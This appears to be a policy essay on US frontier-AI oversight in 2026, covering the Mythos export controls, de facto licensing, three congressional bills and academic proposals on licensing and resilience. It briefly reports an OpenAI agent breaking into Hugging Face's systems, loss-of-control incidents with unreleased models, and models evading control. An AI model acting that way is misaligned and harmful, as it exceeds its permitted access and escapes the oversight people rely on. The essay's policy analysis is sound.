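In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order expressly did not authorise any compulsory licence. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls the order "a textbook example of soft law".

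Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because a public service cannot easily check each user's nationality. Both became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

OpenAI had been preparing to launch GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it, and in early November they were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

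### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is "'voluntary' in name only". The think tank strongly criticizes the administration, but it points out that experts across the political spectrum agree. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also treats the review as licensing in practice.

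The claim is largely right in practice, although a developer that skips the review breaks no law. OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products when it held back a model until officials agreed to a wider launch. Informal pressure had closed Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant in much the same way. The extent of this pressure is uncertain because no developer has openly refused a request to delay a release, so nobody knows whether the government would use export controls again.

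The arrangement lacks much of what makes a licence fair and useful. A company that applies to build a reactor can read the safety rules and, if the regulator refuses, learn why and challenge the decision in court. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987, it gave its reasons, and it later published its evaluation of the restart plan. AI developers have no comparable document setting out what would keep their next model on the market. American export-control law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual kinds of court review.

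Emergency power without published criteria combines the faults of soft and hard law. The public cannot rely on it any more than on a voluntary pledge, because officials can ignore a danger without breaking any rule. It can also keep a useful product from people who need it, as a statute can. It lacks the usual benefits of both, because other governments and researchers cannot learn from secret criteria and companies cannot plan around them.

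Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying one company's model while approving a rival's. It has no evidence that either has happened and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which made it harder for outsiders to trust the decision.

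There is a reasonable case for keeping some details secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to pass them, and a precise description of a model's hacking skills might help criminals. These risks do not justify hiding who makes the decision, what level of danger matters, how long a restriction can last or how to appeal. Courts have required such safeguards when officials license speech, and may require them here if they decide that releasing a model is a form of speech.

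Another objection is that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned. Delays of 12 and 19 days are unlikely to do that by themselves. Uncertainty may do more harm, because a developer planning a launch cannot tell whether officials will object or how long they will take.

### Three bills in Congress

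Congress could replace this improvised power with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

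| Bill | Trigger | Power to block | When it would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, for up to 90 days at a time (July version) | Main rules due within 180 days of enactment (July version) |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release of an advanced model | The developer could not release the model without approval | Would need a new regulator first |
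| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or a serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so all three will almost certainly need a fresh start in the next one.

The FRONTIER Act best addresses the complaints about the events of June. The July version, as described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from help with weapons, harmful actions without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final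 one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would apparently rule out using export controls for this purpose again.

A developer that defied a final order for 90 days could owe up to $900 million per violation, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A large company can pay such a penalty and can expect to face it, unlike damages after a catastrophe. The penalty therefore gives the company a reason to stop even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely.

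The same version has a weaker standard for routine oversight. Licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard leaves out the value of waiting, so an assessor who applied only this standard could approve a deployment even when testing first would be worth more, as in the earlier worked example.

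The MONITOR Act would reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Suppose 2 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. It will flag about 11 models, of which fewer than two are dangerous. A regulator who must prove that a flagged model is an imminent threat has only a 14 percent chance of being right. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, all 11 may have to wait. Delaying nine or ten safe models would be excessive if the danger were a small fraud, but reasonable if it were a pandemic.

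A licence required only at release would not address dangers that arise inside the laboratory before then. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI and allied groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

**The SAFE AI Act** would cover internal deployment by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses how quickly AI improves. The regulator could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified degree of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit could solve the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for abandoning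 its own commitment to pause, because American competitors would have to stop too.

Its main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its measures would start. But a shorter deadline would not necessarily bring protection sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan for reviewing models before release and concludes that the review would be only as effective as the agency running it, since the government would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a similar criticism of the July bill, which gives an official 180 days to write the main rules but creates the official's post in a single line of definitions.

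The SAFE Act therefore sensibly separates immediate emergency powers from later standards. But emergency powers work only if somebody recognises the emergency and the developer can act on the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). That would help with a model running on the company's own computers, but not with copies that other people had already downloaded or stolen.

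Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company says the draft reflects sensible policies it has supported since June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. He has a point, because a statute that defines an emergency power can also limit it. Whether that limit is a fault depends on how much one trusts officials to act without published criteria.

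A weak federal law could also displace stronger state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet, but thought its sweeping restrictions on state laws would make it do more harm than good. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have barred new state rules on the matters it covered. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Leaving stronger state laws in place lets states correct a federal mistake, though companies may then have to follow several sets of rules.

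### Licensing before the danger is visible

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for government intervention before the events of 2026. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report work on frontier models, and ways to make developers comply. For example, an authority could punish violations, or governments could license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development.

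Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating frontier AI. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, companies struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models can spread quickly. The third reason is mainly about irreversibility, because nobody can recall every copy of a public model. Since nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous, they thought regulators should assume that the next generation could be.

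If they are right, a rule that takes effect only after a clear warning may come too late. But their assumption could also justify licensing every new generation of models, no matter how many earlier ones had proved safe. Developers have released several generations since 2023 without a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the highest estimates of risk, though a few years is a short record for a technology whose abilities keep changing.

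Licensing could also strengthen the companies that already lead. A large developer can pay lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new one. OpenAI, a leading developer, once advocated licences for powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that overregulation is a danger and that their definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a law.

These objections apply much less to registration. A duty to tell the government about a large training run costs little and keeps nobody out of the market. It would be worthwhile even if the chance of a catastrophe were small, because officials cannot use an emergency power over a model they do not know exists.

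### Principles first, detailed rules later

A licensing authority needs standards for judging models, and experts have not agreed on them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments first require developers to follow broad principles of safe development and deployment. Regulators would closely supervise how each company applied the principles and replace them with more specific rules as good practice became clearer.

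This proposal is hard law from the start because its principles would bind developers. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, obligation would be high immediately and precision would increase later. It makes most sense if a detailed rule written too early would require the wrong precautions, as an early law on DNA screening might have done.

The proposal also assumes that regulators will notice a developer's bad interpretation of a principle before the harm becomes irreversible. Reviewers found Japan in compliance with the loosely worded Convention on Nuclear Safety despite the Japanese regulator's conflict of interest, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. A broad principle is very useful to an expert regulator but lets a weak one accept almost anything as compliance.

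Schuett and colleagues recognise this problem and urge governments to build up regulatory expertise quickly. Lawmakers could also write a few exact rules now where the right precaution is already clear. For example, they could require developers to report any loss of control over a model within days, even if nobody was hurt. Lawmakers can write such a rule without knowing how to make a model safe, and the reports would help regulators write better rules later.

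### Building the state's capacity first

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later. They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update, secure channels between allied governments, and the capacity to test models before release. They expect these measures to burden companies very little and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

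They apply option value to the government itself. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that it will eventually need some governance. They also assume that capable institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits for certainty may therefore lack a competent regulator when it needs one.

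Suppose a capable regulator takes three years to build, and there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe in each year without one. If the government starts now, the chance of a catastrophe before the regulator is ready is about 3 percent. If it waits three years for a clear warning and then starts, the chance is about 6 percent. Starting now halves the risk in this invented case, which would be worth a good deal of public money.

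But it does nothing about the remaining 3 percent. AI developers will keep training and using models while officials hire staff, much as TEPCO kept its reactors running while it studied the tsunami risk. Preparing to regulate preserves the government's choice, but a developer could still take an irreversible step in the meantime. Winter and Bullock's proposal is therefore strongest if serious warning signs are likely to come before irreversible harm. If the harm could come first, the government also needs some power to restrain developers while it prepares.

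Liu is more concerned that a temporary soft rule will become permanent, and compares two earlier American frameworks. In 2014 NIST published voluntary guidance on cybersecurity. Federal auditors adapted their annual checks to it in 2016, and a 2017 executive order made federal agencies use it. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors then had to follow it too, and several states gave companies that met recognised security standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

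The Obama administration also hoped to turn its 2012 privacy principles into law. Its 2015 draft bill drew criticism from industry and consumer groups, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu thinks the cybersecurity guidance succeeded because the government controlled the agencies that had to adopt it first, whereas it had no similar control over companies such as Facebook.

She argues that the government can influence AI companies because it buys their products and having it as a customer helps their reputation. This could work for models that agencies buy, but it is less promising for models that companies use only in their own research. A developer with enough private customers could also give up federal contracts. The NIST guidance is still voluntary for most private infrastructure. Procurement can spread good practice, but it is a poor way to stop a developer that expects to gain more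 by going ahead.

### International duties and the case against global control

National laws do not fully address harm that can cross borders. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. It has since held that states must take reasonable care to prevent serious environmental damage to their neighbours. If courts extended this duty to AI, the countries that host leading developers would have to supervise them, even without a new treaty.

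Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued in July 2023 that governments should not accept the AI industry's assurances that self-regulation is enough. He wanted them to ban or suspend any AI technology that companies could not operate in line with human rights law, until adequate safeguards existed. His argument depends more on who makes the decision than on the risk of catastrophe, because the people whose rights are at risk have no part in a company's decision.

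The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours should never be allowed. Its supporters included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They wanted clear limits in place before the harm became irreversible. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

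An AI treaty would have an advantage over the biological weapons ban because far fewer countries would need to restrain dangerous work at first. The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and places other frontier developers in the United States and China. The largest training runs also need enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a biological laboratory. But the few powerful states that could make a treaty work could just as easily block it, and they may want to keep a technology that gives them an advantage.

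Thierer thinks a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He argued in 2023 that many countries would reject bans or pauses, and that strict enforcement would require intrusive surveillance of computing. In his view, a global authority with that much power could itself be dangerous. He too worries about concentrated control, but he fears it more from governments than from companies.

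This is a good argument against a single authority over all computing, but a weaker one against a limited treaty. Thierer accepts treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit factories and have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, without anything like a world government. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining the convention. A narrow AI treaty with inspections might work similarly, restraining most governments without reliably stopping a determined one.

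### Resilience instead of control

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will limit how quickly it does so. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform their institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, for instance through secure software or hospitals that can handle a sudden epidemic.

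Their view is most convincing for harms that depend on widespread adoption of AI. If companies need years to reorganise their work around it, governments have time to notice job losses and respond. Resilience also protects against developers, including foreign ones, who ignore every rule, so it avoids much of the weakest-link problem.

Some of AI's dangers do not depend on organisations adopting it. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face having to install it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Hacking is often a checkable task, because an attack either gets into a system or fails. By their own account, then, AI may improve faster at some kinds of attack than at reforming institutions.

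Better defences can also take years to build. Hospitals and water companies often run old software that many cannot replace quickly. A temporary limit on the most dangerous models would give them time to prepare, if they used it. Resilience could later make some of those limits unnecessary, since a cyberattack that a hospital can recover from in an hour is a much weaker reason to block a release than one that closes the hospital for a month.
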